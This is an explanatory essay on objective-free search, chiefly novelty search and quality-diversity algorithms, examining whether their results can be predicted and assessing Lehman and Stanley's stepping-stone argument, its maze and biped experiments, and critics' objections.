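# Does objective-free search outrun its designers' predictions? The stepping-stone argument and its critics

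## Objective-free search and what it means to predict its output

Objective-free search is a family of computer methods that look for designs or behaviours without scoring how close each candidate comes to a goal. Instead, the program usually builds on candidates that differ from what it has produced before. The methods grew out of evolutionary computation, which borrows its procedures from biological evolution, and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced the best-known method, novelty search, in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their program was far more reliable at finding robot controllers that could cross a difficult maze when it ignored the goal than when it selected for getting close to it.

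### Search, objectives and deception

To set up a search, in the technical sense used here, somebody defines a space of candidates, meaning everything the program could in principle produce. The space might contain every layout of a circuit, or every neural network of a certain type that could steer a robot. It is nearly always too large to test in full, so the program tests a sample of candidates and uses the results to decide where to sample next. An evolutionary algorithm does this with a population. It makes new candidates by making small random changes to old ones or mixing two of them (variation), and it lets only some candidates have offspring (selection). Because offspring start as near-copies of their parents, whatever got a parent chosen tends to persist into the next round (inheritance).

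That loop does not specify the criterion for selection. The criterion is usually an objective, a score that measures how close a candidate is to a stated goal and that the search tries to raise. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this score the fitness function.

A program that searches for an objective is guided only by the scores of candidates it has already tested. It can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the everyday example of a finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger in each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and escaping requires pushing them together first. A search that rewarded distance between the fingers would never find this solution.

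Researchers call a problem deceptive when raising the objective leads the search away from the goal, but their definitions vary. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition concerned short pieces of genetic code that score well separately but combine badly. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. Taken literally, that is too broad, because it also covers problems where the score is flat and gives the search no direction. The term is more useful when limited to problems where the score leads the search in the wrong direction.

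A stepping stone is an intermediate result from which a later, more valued result can be reached. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) claim that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." If so, it may be better to collect whatever is new and build on it. The dispute is over whether the designer can predict what such a search will produce. One answer is that if the designer knows too little about the stepping stones for an objective to guide the search, they also know too little to forecast its results. However, the designer still chooses the space of candidates, the environment and the measure of difference, and those choices limit what the search can produce. People on the two sides often mean different things by "predict".

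### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's first experiment is simple enough to illustrate the different meanings of "predict". A simulated robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four more that indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, turns the readings into steering and speed. These networks are the search's candidates. The population holds 250 of them, and each starts small. When a network reproduces, its offspring's weights change slightly, and the offspring has a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a unit. Each network drives the robot for 400 time steps, and the program records where the robot stops.

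Objective-based search scores a network as *f* = *b* − *d*, where *d* is the distance from the robot's stopping point to the goal and *b* is a constant (300) that keeps the score positive. In a maze without dead ends, this score would climb steadily along the route. The hard map has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot that drives into one scores well, while a robot on the true route must first pass through places that score much worse. Novelty search uses the same networks and mutations but selects robots for stopping where few or none have stopped before.

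In 40 runs on the hard map, novelty search produced a successful network 39 times, random selection four times, and selection by the objective three times (four in one passage of the 2011 article). On an easier map, where the objective was less deceptive, selecting by it succeeded in every run but took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search.

*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) notes that the maze has since become a standard test because of its many dead ends. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) treats the maze as a metaphor for search in general rather than a problem of finding a route, which anyone could draw from above. The walls represent barriers and the cul-de-sacs local optima.

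### What "predict" can mean

Suppose a designer is about to start a forty-first run of novelty search on the hard map.

She might try to write down the winning network, weight by weight, without simulating the run. Lehman and Stanley, citing a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice, remark that in general nobody can know the outcome of an algorithm without running it. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a particular program may still have a shortcut. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) illustrates both cases with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their eight neighbours. A little thought shows that certain patterns will never change. But the R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find that out is to run it. The maze run is probably more like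 the R pentomino, though Lehman and Stanley don't prove that it lacks a shortcut.

A designer can, however, predict the output by running a copy of the program. Its "random" changes normally come from a deterministic generator, so a second computer with the same code and the same starting number will repeat the run exactly. Bedau's definition of weak emergence relies on this possibility. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules and external conditions "but only by simulation", and he holds that such a state is predictable in principle with complete certainty. Looking further ahead takes more work, and even an ideal calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. A desktop computer can easily do this work for a maze. But if the search already uses all the computing power its designer has, the copy will finish no sooner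 than the original. If people's choices feed into the search, the copy needs those choices as well.

Usually, though, a designer wants to know less than this, such as whether a run will succeed and what the winning robot will do. Thirty-nine of forty runs succeeded, so success in another run is very likely. In typical runs the winning robot drove straight through the maze, and the winning networks had about 33 connections on average, with a standard deviation of 9. A designer can use these results to forecast the kind of output and its statistics without knowing anything about any individual network. Bedau makes the same point about gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life grid. In general, the only way to tell whether a given random start will soon produce a glider is to watch it. But anyone who watches enough random starts can measure how often gliders appear and state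 the result as a law of probability.

Some evidence suggests that this carries over to systems that evolve. *Weak Emergence* describes a model by the physicist Norman Packard in which simulated agents forage, reproduce and die, with no score beyond survival. Earlier work with fixed mutation rates had found that populations did best just below a threshold, somewhere between one mutation in a thousand and one in a hundred, where the gene pool is neither frozen nor chaotic. Bedau and a colleague then made the mutation rate itself heritable. If the threshold reflected a real balance between keeping old strategies and trying new ones, rates ought to evolve towards it, and they did. When they scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the rates rose and later fell back, again as the hypothesis implied, although nobody could have named the surviving strategies in advance. The account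 is retrospective, so it is hard to say how firm the expectation was beforehand. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* similarly reports that processes in simple grid systems can be predictable at a coarser level of description even when there is no shortcut to predicting them cell by cell. Those systems do not evolve, so they show only that unpredictable details and predictable coarse behaviour can coexist.

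A statistical forecast is reliable only if the new run resembles the old ones. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, and objective-based search in 2. A designer who relied on novelty search's earlier record of 39 successes in 40 runs would have been badly wrong. Someone who understood the mechanism might have predicted the drop, because a robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls. Lehman and Stanley had raised this worry before they ran the test.

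It is harder to predict when a search will succeed than whether it will. Successful novelty runs on the hard map took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236, so even a designer who is nearly sure that a run will find a solution has little idea when. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes a similar case in industry, an evolutionary algorithm for packing problems. Its solutions are all perfectly understandable, but the time it needs to reach one fluctuates wildly. If a search is meant to go on indefinitely, the designer also has to predict whether it will keep producing new results. In a walled maze, with behaviour measured by stopping place, new results must eventually run out.

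A designer may also guarantee that some kind of output will not appear. Before any run, she can promise that no robot will stop outside the outer walls of the enclosed maze, provided the simulator has no bug that lets one through. A promise that no robot will hit a wall is a different matter. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, propose a version of it as a research benchmark, in which the search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes. Ordinary novelty search would do badly at this, since early in a run hitting a different wall counts as new and earns offspring. The benchmark is also stricter than a promise about the final result because it covers everything tried along the way, which matters if the robot is real and breakable.

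A clean record isn't a guarantee either, because a behaviour that occurs in 7% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of not appearing in any of the forty.

The guarantees that do hold come from the environment. Lehman and Stanley answer the charge that novelty search amounts to trying everything by pointing out that a robot in a maze can do only a limited number of things. These limits make the search feasible, and the designer can also use them to predict something about what it can produce.

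### Surprise and unpredictability in principle

Whether a result was foreseen depends on who is judging. Ronald and Sipper analyse surprise as a gap between two languages. The designer specifies a robot in sensor readings and motor commands, while an observer describes its behaviour as avoiding walls or picking up litter. The link between the two is not obvious even to someone who knows the design. In their imagined example, an engineer evolves a cleaning robot that collects 72% of the litter on an office floor. It does what the client asked for, but the engineer is still amazed each time he thinks about it. They call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning surprise within known bounds, and expect it to fade in some cases as engineers gain experience with a method.

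Unpredictability in principle is a much stronger condition than surprise, because it means that no method could compute the result in advance, however able the predictor. Surprise and unpredictability in principle can each occur without the other. A designer who selects for closeness to the goal may be surprised when her robots pile up in a dead end, but *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) observes that the trap is directly visible to a human who looks at the map. Conversely, an endless computation may go on producing patterns without surprising anyone, even if no algorithm could determine whether a particular pattern will ever appear.

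By this standard the forty-first run is predictable in principle, because it stops after at most 250,000 evaluations and a faster machine could finish a copy first. Strict unpredictability arises with questions that have no time limit. For instance, Bedau notes that no algorithm can determine for every Game of Life pattern whether it will ever stabilise. Somebody with more data, more computing power or a better theory could have foreseen many of the results that surprise a designer.

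Philosophers disagree about whether "only by simulation" describes a system itself or what we can know about it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that the phrase describes what we can know, and answers with a reading on which it describes the system. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, also applies it to the system. He argues that some processes are incompressible, meaning that no computation reaches their outcome by a shorter path, regardless of anyone's cognitive abilities. If he is right, better designers will not find a shortcut through an incompressible run, though they may still get better at predicting its statistics, its pace or what it excludes.

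### The main positions

Stanley and Lehman hold that the steps to an ambitious result seldom resemble it, so nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. There is also a stronger, mathematical argument that some questions about the output of open-ended search cannot be answered by any algorithm. Another argument, from the growth of knowledge, is that predicting a discovery in full means having already made it. On an observer-relative view, the same search can be unpredictable to one observer and quite predictable to another who knows more. Critics of the stepping-stone argument reply that searches with well-chosen objectives do as well as objective-free ones, in which case the designer at least knows what the search is for. Others stress that finite computing resources and a fixed environment limit what any search can produce, whatever it selects for. Ecoffet and colleagues leave the matter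 to experiment. They suggest that the qualitative effects of a small initial change may be intractable to predict, but that there may still be higher-level regularities to find and use.

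## The argument that the steps to great discoveries cannot be foreseen

The stepping-stone argument began as a claim about algorithms. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley argued that evolutionary programs had never produced anything as complex as a living organism because the programs selected for an objective. In their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extended the argument to invention, education and science funding.

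### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An ambitious goal lies many steps away from anything the search has found so far.
2. The steps that lead to the goal seldom resemble it.
3. An objective rewards candidates for resembling the goal.
4. Therefore a search that follows the objective discards the steps it needs.

A simulated two-legged robot that is learning to walk will fall over at first, whichever controller it uses. If the score is the distance covered, the best early controller may be the one that falls the farthest, and the search will then favour controllers that fall even farther. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, quotes Stanley and Lehman's suggestion that falling down while kicking the legs might be a better step towards walking, but a search for distance would discard a controller that did this.

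Lehman and Stanley draw on the philosopher John Stuart Mill for the premise about resemblance. Mill called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must look like the phenomenon, and Lehman and Stanley think typical fitness functions rest on this fallacy. That is fair for a score such as distance to the goal, but a designer who knew the steps could instead reward the robot first for kicking, then for balancing, then for taking a step. They consider this remedy and answer that, for an ambitious goal, working out the right sequence beforehand may be difficult or impossible. Without this claim about what designers can know, the argument shows only that crude objectives fail.

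Lehman and Stanley also argue that processes which keep innovating, such as biological evolution or technology, can't have a single fixed goal. If the goal were deceptive, progress would stall at a dead end. If it weren't, the process would reach the goal and stop. The argument doesn't cover goals with no end point, such as making ever faster computers. Reproduction might be a goal of that kind for evolution, but they reply that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so by that measure most of what people admire in evolution is a step backwards.

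### From search to prediction

The argument doesn't show that outcomes are unpredictable. It is about working backwards from a goal, as when somebody who wants to build a computer can't work out that she needs a vacuum tube. Predicting outcomes means working forwards, from the vacuum tube to what it will lead to. One of these tasks can be hard while the other is easy. For example, a computer can multiply two very large primes in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product may take longer than anybody can wait.

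The conclusion that nobody can predict the outcome requires the further premise that there is no easier way to find out where a step leads than to take it. A score based on resemblance won't show where a step leads, but a forecaster can use other things, such as a theory of how the parts work or statistics from earlier searches.

Stanley seems to hold the extra premise, at least about technology. *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, a review of a debate about the risks of AI, reports his view that even a superintelligence would not foresee future technologies much better than people do. He thinks the task is so complex that any intelligence would have to proceed by incremental research and real experiments. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the stepping-stone argument. Someone could accept every premise about objectives and still think that a much better theorist would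 see several steps further ahead.

Most of Stanley and Lehman's claims about prediction are weaker than this. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, quoted at length in reading notes by the arts and research network FoAM, says there is no way to say "exactly which treasures can be reached." In Jim O'Shaughnessy's 2025 interview *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, Stanley made a vague forecast when he said that one can organise a search so that something interesting will happen, though he can't say what.

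Lehman and Stanley also make specific forecasts. They reason that a two-legged robot rewarded for novelty will run out of new ways to fall and will then have to walk some distance to do anything new. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that he had reasoned the same way about a simulated racing car before novelty search existed. Once the car had crashed into everything it could, it would eventually have to drive round the track.

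If this reasoning is sound, a designer can sometimes predict an important result of objective-free search from what she knows about the environment. But the reasoning holds only if the easy kinds of novelty run out, and they didn't in the maze with two outer walls missing.

### Vacuum tubes and other cases

The standard historical example is the vacuum tube, a device that controls electric current through a vacuum. kingcnut (2026), in *Review Essay*, explains that engineers first used these tubes to detect radio signals, by turning a rapidly alternating current into a direct one. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable electronic computer, later needed more than 18,000 of them. Someone trying to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers.

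Stanley asked O'Shaughnessy to imagine somebody around 1850 telling a roomful of brilliant scientists to stop playing with vacuum tubes and build a computer. He thought the world would have ended up with neither vacuum tubes nor computers. Charles Babbage's work is a fairly close real example. In the 1830s he designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, and never finished it. He had the goal but lacked the parts, which fits Stanley's point. But his design also shows that an invention can be foreseen even when the steps to it can't, since he conceived of the computer about a century before ENIAC.

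FoAM's extracts contain several more examples. The Wright brothers needed an engine for their aeroplane, but nobody had invented engines with aeroplanes in mind. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll without anybody aiming for it. A human ancestor resembled a flatworm and was notable for its matching left and right sides, but nobody looking at it would have foreseen that its descendants would write poetry. Stanley and Lehman generalise: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind."

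The steps to a discovery could be unforeseeable even if people invented every prerequisite deliberately, for another purpose. The engineers who improved vacuum tubes, for example, wanted better radio reception. Lehman and Stanley accept this, and describe technology and art as processes in which many people pursue different and conflicting objectives while the process as a whole has none. So the historical cases support having a variety of goals in a society much more than they support an individual inventor having no goal.

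The last step is often deliberate as well. The Wright brothers were trying to fly. kingcnut describes Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin as a happy accident, but Fleming couldn't purify it into a usable drug, and a team led by Howard Florey did much of that work. Chance and foresight both played a part in the invention of the microwave oven. In the mid-1940s the engineer Percy Spencer was standing near a magnetron, a tube that produces microwaves for radar, when the chocolate bar in his pocket melted. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, point out that although the melting was an accident, the invention wasn't, because Spencer understood what he had seen. They think he would have invented the oven just the same if the chocolate had melted on another day. An expert who saw the chocolate melt could predict the oven quite well, even though nobody working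 on early magnetrons could have been expected to.

Stanley and Lehman allow for this kind of foresight over short distances. Hersh quotes their concession that "objectives are well and good when they are sufficiently modest," and they say that it makes sense to follow an objective when the goal is only one stepping stone away. Their statements differ on how far to abandon objectives beyond that. A slide in Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reads, "You can only find things by not looking for them." Stanley later took a position that is much easier to defend, telling O'Shaughnessy that it would be a perversion of his point to conclude that nobody should ever have an objective. He wants some research money to go to projects whose results can't be named in advance, and he is content for other grants to fund modest work with predictable results.

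### What takes the objective's place

A search without an objective still needs a way to decide what to keep. Novelty search keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, and Lehman and Stanley call this difference a proxy for stepping stones. They think anything really different gives the search a new place to start from, though they don't claim to know which candidates will lead to discoveries.

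One common objection is that novelty is just another objective. Defenders of novelty search answer that an objective specifies where in the space the search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular region and depends on what the search has already found. This seems right, and it affects what a designer can predict. A designer who selects for an objective knows roughly what a successful run will produce. If she knows only how the program measures novelty, she has to work out the likely results from the environment and the space of candidates.

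Stanley and Lehman usually discuss human inquiry in terms of interestingness. Stanley rejects the common reading of this as advice to act at random. He told O'Shaughnessy that an expert who finds an idea interesting is drawing on everything she has learned over decades. He thinks she may have more information than someone who follows a distant objective, because she knows her own past well but very little about the circumstances in which anyone might reach the goal.

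But knowing the past well helps only if it contains some clue about which ideas will lead further. Stanley and Lehman seem to think it does. In FoAM's extracts, they define interesting ideas as the ones that open up new possibilities, and they praise people who can sense potential before they know what it is. Yet Stanley writes on one of his slides that innovative processes preserve stepping stones "not because of where they might lead" but for reasons of their own. These accounts don't fit together very well, because an expert who can tell that an idea will open up possibilities is predicting something about its future, even if she can't name a single result. So the advice to follow what is interesting works best if the premise that the steps cannot be foreseen is partly false.

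They also recommend keeping many past results, because this gives a search more places to start from when an opportunity turns up. In a society, this means letting people disagree about what is worth doing, since a consensus would send everybody down the same path. Stanley appeals to self-interest, arguing that you should want other people not to follow the path you think is right, because they will produce the stepping stones to your own discoveries.

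### Hindsight and uncounted failures

Someone who works backwards from a famous invention can choose which ancestors to mention. For the computer, they could cite the vacuum tube, which looks nothing like one, or mechanical calculators, which look much more like one and which people built in order to calculate. They can also choose how far back to go. Almost any invention has strange-looking ancestors if one goes back far enough, while its immediate predecessor often looks very similar. A test of whether the steps seldom resemble the goal would need a rule for picking the steps that didn't depend on how odd they look.

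Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* criticizes the book for asserting its historical claims without trying to validate them, and for relying far too heavily on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The first complaint seems fair, but the second is less convincing on this point because Picbreeder recorded every choice its visitors made. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that this record attracted him to the site, since the history of life on Earth survives only in scattered fossils. A complete record makes it much harder to pick convenient ancestors, though someone still has to decide which finished pictures to trace back.

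Ignoring the failures is a bigger problem. UnHerd's *Does Dominic Cummings get survivorship bias* makes the general objection, though it doesn't discuss Stanley and Lehman. If about 10,000 people toss coins and drop out at their first tails, nine or ten will throw ten heads in a row, and they may then write books about their method. The economist Gary Smith looked at two well-known business books that had picked out excellent companies and described what they had in common. After publication, almost exactly half of the companies did worse than the market.

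Stanley and Lehman's example of Nintendo is subject to survivorship bias. In FoAM's extracts, the company begins with playing cards and then tries taxis, short-stay hotels and instant rice before it succeeds with toys and, later, video games. It nearly went bankrupt along the way. Companies that changed direction as freely but went bankrupt are much less likely to appear in a book about greatness. Judging whether following one's interests works better than pursuing an ambitious goal requires knowing how often each succeeds, and a list of successes doesn't give either rate.

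Stanley makes a related mistake when he argues that serendipity isn't luck. He told O'Shaughnessy that the people on Wikipedia's list of serendipitous discoveries nearly always have good track records, which would be odd if their discoveries were random. But people with good track records may also be more likely to have their accidents written down, so the list is poor evidence that expertise helps. He is probably still right that it does, as it did for Spencer.

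He admits that people who follow their interests may fail, and treats this as a matter of how much risk a person wants to take. He guarantees only that people who don't pursue what interests them won't do anything interesting. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how likely people who do pursue their interests are to succeed.

The best reply to the objection comes from the computer experiments, because their results include the failures. The success rates on the hard maze, for example, cover every run of both methods. Hersh takes results like these as quantitative support for approaching cancer or poverty by looking for whatever is new and interesting. This extrapolates a very long way from a maze, where a simulated robot can fail thousands of times with almost no loss of time or money and the program can check automatically whether it has reached the exit. Atomic Object similarly notes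 that people have neither the time nor the money to try every stepping stone, and that somebody has to recognise the valuable results. Stanley can reply that experts don't search blindly, but their time is expensive too.

### Achievements that people planned

Some very ambitious projects reached the goals their planners set. Communications of the ACM describes the Apollo moon landings as the capstone of a series of huge American projects that began with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and continued with nuclear submarines, long-range missiles and hydrogen bombs. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's vision for the space programme shaped Apollo.

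kingcnut considers the moon landings and defends Stanley and Lehman. NASA faced serious unknowns, but it could break many of the steps down into engineering problems. In 1865, when Jules Verne half-seriously proposed firing people into space from a giant cannon, nobody could have done that. On this view, a plan succeeds once other people have already laid most of the stones. This also fits the Manhattan Project, which began only after physicists had discovered nuclear fission while studying something else.

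Planners also don't need to foresee every step if they can check the doubtful ones early enough. Math Blog's *Genius Breakthroughs and the Manhattan Project* quotes Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the project, as saying that all the plans would have come to nothing if a few unpredictable nuclear cross sections had differed by a factor of two. A cross section measures how likely a particle is to react with a nucleus. The project therefore needed luck, but physicists could measure the cross sections and find out whether the plan was possible before they had built a bomb.

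### Whether the thesis is circular

If every planned success, including the moon landings, is judged modest in hindsight because its planners could foresee the steps, then no example could ever count against the thesis.

Some of Stanley and Lehman's wording suggests this reading. FoAM's extracts include the claim that "any problem without deception is trivial," because the steps to its solution would be obvious. kingcnut also reports them arguing that ambitious objectives are deceptive by nature. Lehman and Stanley define deception loosely, so that a problem counts as deceptive if a reasonable search fails to reach the goal. Taken together, these statements make "ambitious objectives can't be reached by following them" true by definition. We could then learn nothing from it about Apollo, or about which goals to give up.

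A comment under *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* points to a second possible weakness in the claim. The commenter mentions A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance. With a suitable estimate, it solves a maze efficiently while aiming at the exit the whole time. So a maze is deceptive only in combination with a particular score. Stanley and Lehman can answer that nobody has a good enough estimate for an ambitious goal. That may well be true, but they then need to identify ambitious goals by something other than the lack of a good estimate.

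One way to avoid circularity is to measure ambition separately, before anybody knows whether the search will succeed. Lehman and Stanley did this in a later experiment with 360 randomly generated mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest route to the goal. Objective-based search did worse as the routes got longer, and novelty search did significantly better than it on the longer ones. With a measure like this, the thesis could have turned out false, so it isn't circular. In a comparable test for human projects, experts would rate the difficulty of various goals in advance, and researchers would then count how many of the hardest ones people reached by aiming at them. Apollo would count as a success for planning, but a single success is weak evidence against a thesis about "most" ambitious objectives.

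Novelty search also got worse in the same experiment as the routes lengthened, and no method reliably solved many mazes with a shortest route of more than 80 squares. Stanley and Lehman accept that no method reliably reaches a particular distant target. They recommend objective-free search to people who are willing to accept whatever it finds.

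## How novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms work

How the algorithm works partly determines how much a designer can predict about what such a search will find. She sets some parts of the algorithm before the run, and the rest are determined during it.

### Scoring novelty

Before novelty search can start, the designer has to choose what the program will record about each candidate. For the maze robot this was the stopping place, which takes two numbers. Those numbers are the candidate's behaviour, and all the values they could take make up the behaviour space. The program then repeats six steps:

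1. It evaluates a candidate, for instance by letting a network drive the robot.
2. It records the candidate's behaviour.
3. It finds the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and the archive, a stored collection of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The average distance to these neighbours is the candidate's novelty score.
4. It selects candidates with high scores as parents.
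5. It makes offspring by varying the parents.
6. It adds a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest neighbours and dist is the designer's measure of difference.

Suppose that *k* is 2, the goal is at (0,3), and the archive holds three stopping places: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). Robot A stops at (1,1) and robot B at (4,3). A's two nearest neighbours are 1 and 1.41 units away, so its novelty is about 1.21. B's are 4.12 and 4.24 units away, so its novelty is about 4.18. But A is only 2.24 units from the goal, while B is 4 units from it. The objective picks A and novelty picks B. (For simplicity, this compares the robots only with the archive. If they also count as each other's neighbours, B's novelty falls to about 3.86 and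 A's doesn't change.)

Suppose B is added to the archive and another robot stops close to it, at (4,2). This robot's novelty score would have been 3.80 before B was added, but now it is only 2.30. Its distance from the goal is 4.12 in both cases. So a designer can calculate the objective score of every stopping place before the run starts, but novelty scores depend on what the run has already found.

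In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and adjusted the archive's threshold automatically. It fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering the archive whatever its score. The archive discourages the search from returning to places the population has left, which would otherwise look new again.

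The goal plays no part in selection, but the program still checks every candidate against it to know when to stop.

The designer therefore fixes the maze, the type of network, the mutation rates, the recorded behaviour and the measure of distance. What counts as new at any moment depends on which places the robots have already reached during the run. Lehman and Stanley argue that the order in which behaviours appear is partly predictable. Their networks start small and gain units and connections over time, so simple behaviours should generally appear before complicated ones.

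### The maze results

The table shows how each method of selecting parents performed in the maze experiment. A robot that stopped within five units of the goal counted as a solution. The 2011 article repeats the figures from the 2008 paper, so both report the same experiment.

| Map | Selection by | Runs solved, of 40 | Mean evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Objective | 40 | 56,334 |
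| Easier | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Easier | Random choice | 21 | Not given |
| Hard | Objective | 3 | Not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Random choice | 4 | Not given |

Selecting for the objective helped on the easier map, since random selection failed there in almost half of the runs, but on the hard map it did no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search also found smaller networks on the easier map, averaging about 25 connections against 67 for objective-based search. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with the objective gave more exact ones.

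Lehman and Stanley then limited the archive to the 250 latest entries on the hard map. This made no significant difference, and all 40 runs succeeded. In another test on the same map, they recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route instead of once at the end, which gave a behaviour space of 400 dimensions. The search still found solutions consistently, without a significant loss of speed, although a space that large might have led it through endless variants of useless routes.

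Recording less information also did little harm, as long as robots that stopped far apart were still recorded as different. The program divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Lehman and Stanley tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, and only four of the 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid had 16 squares, and the search needed only about three times as many evaluations as before.

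When the program recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end may be as far from the goal as one on the true route, and by this measure the two are identical. Once the search has found the dead end, the robot on the true route no longer counts as new, so the program may discard a stepping stone to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley had expected this failure and had also argued that the 400-dimensional space would be manageable, but they call the success of the coarse grids counter-intuitive. So people who understood the mechanism well could predict some effects of changing the behaviour space but not others. The choice of space matters a great deal, since one poor choice reduced the success rate from 39 in 40 to 11 in 40.

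### Learning to walk

Lehman and Stanley's second test was a simulated two-legged robot in three dimensions. It had six joint movements to control, but its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. The objective was the distance travelled. For novelty search, the behaviour was the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second, so the program could distinguish two robots that reached the same spot in different ways.

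This test had no finish line, so success was measured by distance. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robot in each run travelled an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with objective-based search. The furthest any robot walked was 13.7 metres and 6.8 metres, respectively. Lehman and Stanley's plot of progress over 600,000 evaluations shows novelty search ahead even at the beginning, when one might expect direct selection for distance to have an advantage.

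These results bear on their forecast that a robot rewarded for novelty would run out of ways to fall and start to walk. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the objective runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. But the distances in the novelty runs varied widely, with a mean of 4.04 metres and a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. Someone who accepted the reasoning could have expected most novelty runs to produce a walker but would have had little idea how far it would walk.

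Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a gait it has already found, unless the better gait counts as new. Lehman and Stanley suggest using an objective to refine the most promising results of novelty search. Quality-diversity algorithms select for both difference and performance throughout the run.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features of the candidates, then divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), a survey of quality-diversity methods for generating game content, describes the procedure. The program starts with random candidates and places each one in the cell that matches its features. If the cell is already occupied, the program keeps only the better-performing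 candidate. It then repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, varies it, evaluates the offspring and places it by the same rule.

Suppose the candidates are robots assembled from fixed blocks and movable joints, and performance is the distance a robot covers. An invented grid with four cells might develop as follows:

| | One joint | Two joints |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed block | 0.5 m, unchanged | 2 m, unchanged |
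| Two fixed blocks | Empty, then 0.2 m | 1 m, then 3 m |

The program first makes a robot with one block and two joints that covers 1.5 metres. It discards this robot because its cell already holds one that covers 2 metres. Next it makes a robot with two blocks and one joint that covers 0.2 metres. This is the worst robot so far, but its cell is empty, so the program keeps it. Later it picks this robot as a parent and adds a joint. The offspring covers 3 metres and replaces the robot in the bottom-right cell. A search that kept only the robots that travelled farthest would have discarded the parent.

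MAP-Elites uses a performance score, so it isn't objective-free in the way novelty search is. But candidates compete only with others in the same cell, so a poor design survives unless the search finds a better one of the same kind.

The designer knows every cell of the grid before the run. She knows that any robot with two blocks and one joint will go in the bottom-left cell, and that the performance in a cell will never go down if evaluations are exact. She doesn't know how good each robot will be, what it will look like beyond those two numbers, or which cell its ancestors will come from.

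A designer can sometimes also work out that a cell must stay empty. Gravina and colleagues describe a grid of *Super Mario Bros* scenes, arranged by which of six game mechanics each scene involved. Some combinations never appeared because the mechanics depended on each other. For example, a player can't kill an enemy without at least jumping, so anybody who knew the game's rules could have predicted that no scene would involve a kill without a jump.

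In most versions of MAP-Elites the cells are fixed, but MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries redraws their boundaries as candidates accumulate, so that crowded regions get finer divisions. The designer still chooses the features but no longer knows exactly which designs will compete with each other.

### Novelty search with local competition

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 quality-diversity algorithm has no grid and gives every candidate two scores. One is the usual novelty score, and the other depends on how well the candidate performs compared with its nearest neighbours in behaviour space. Gravina and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats these as separate objectives instead of adding them together. Roughly, a candidate does well if no other beats it on both.

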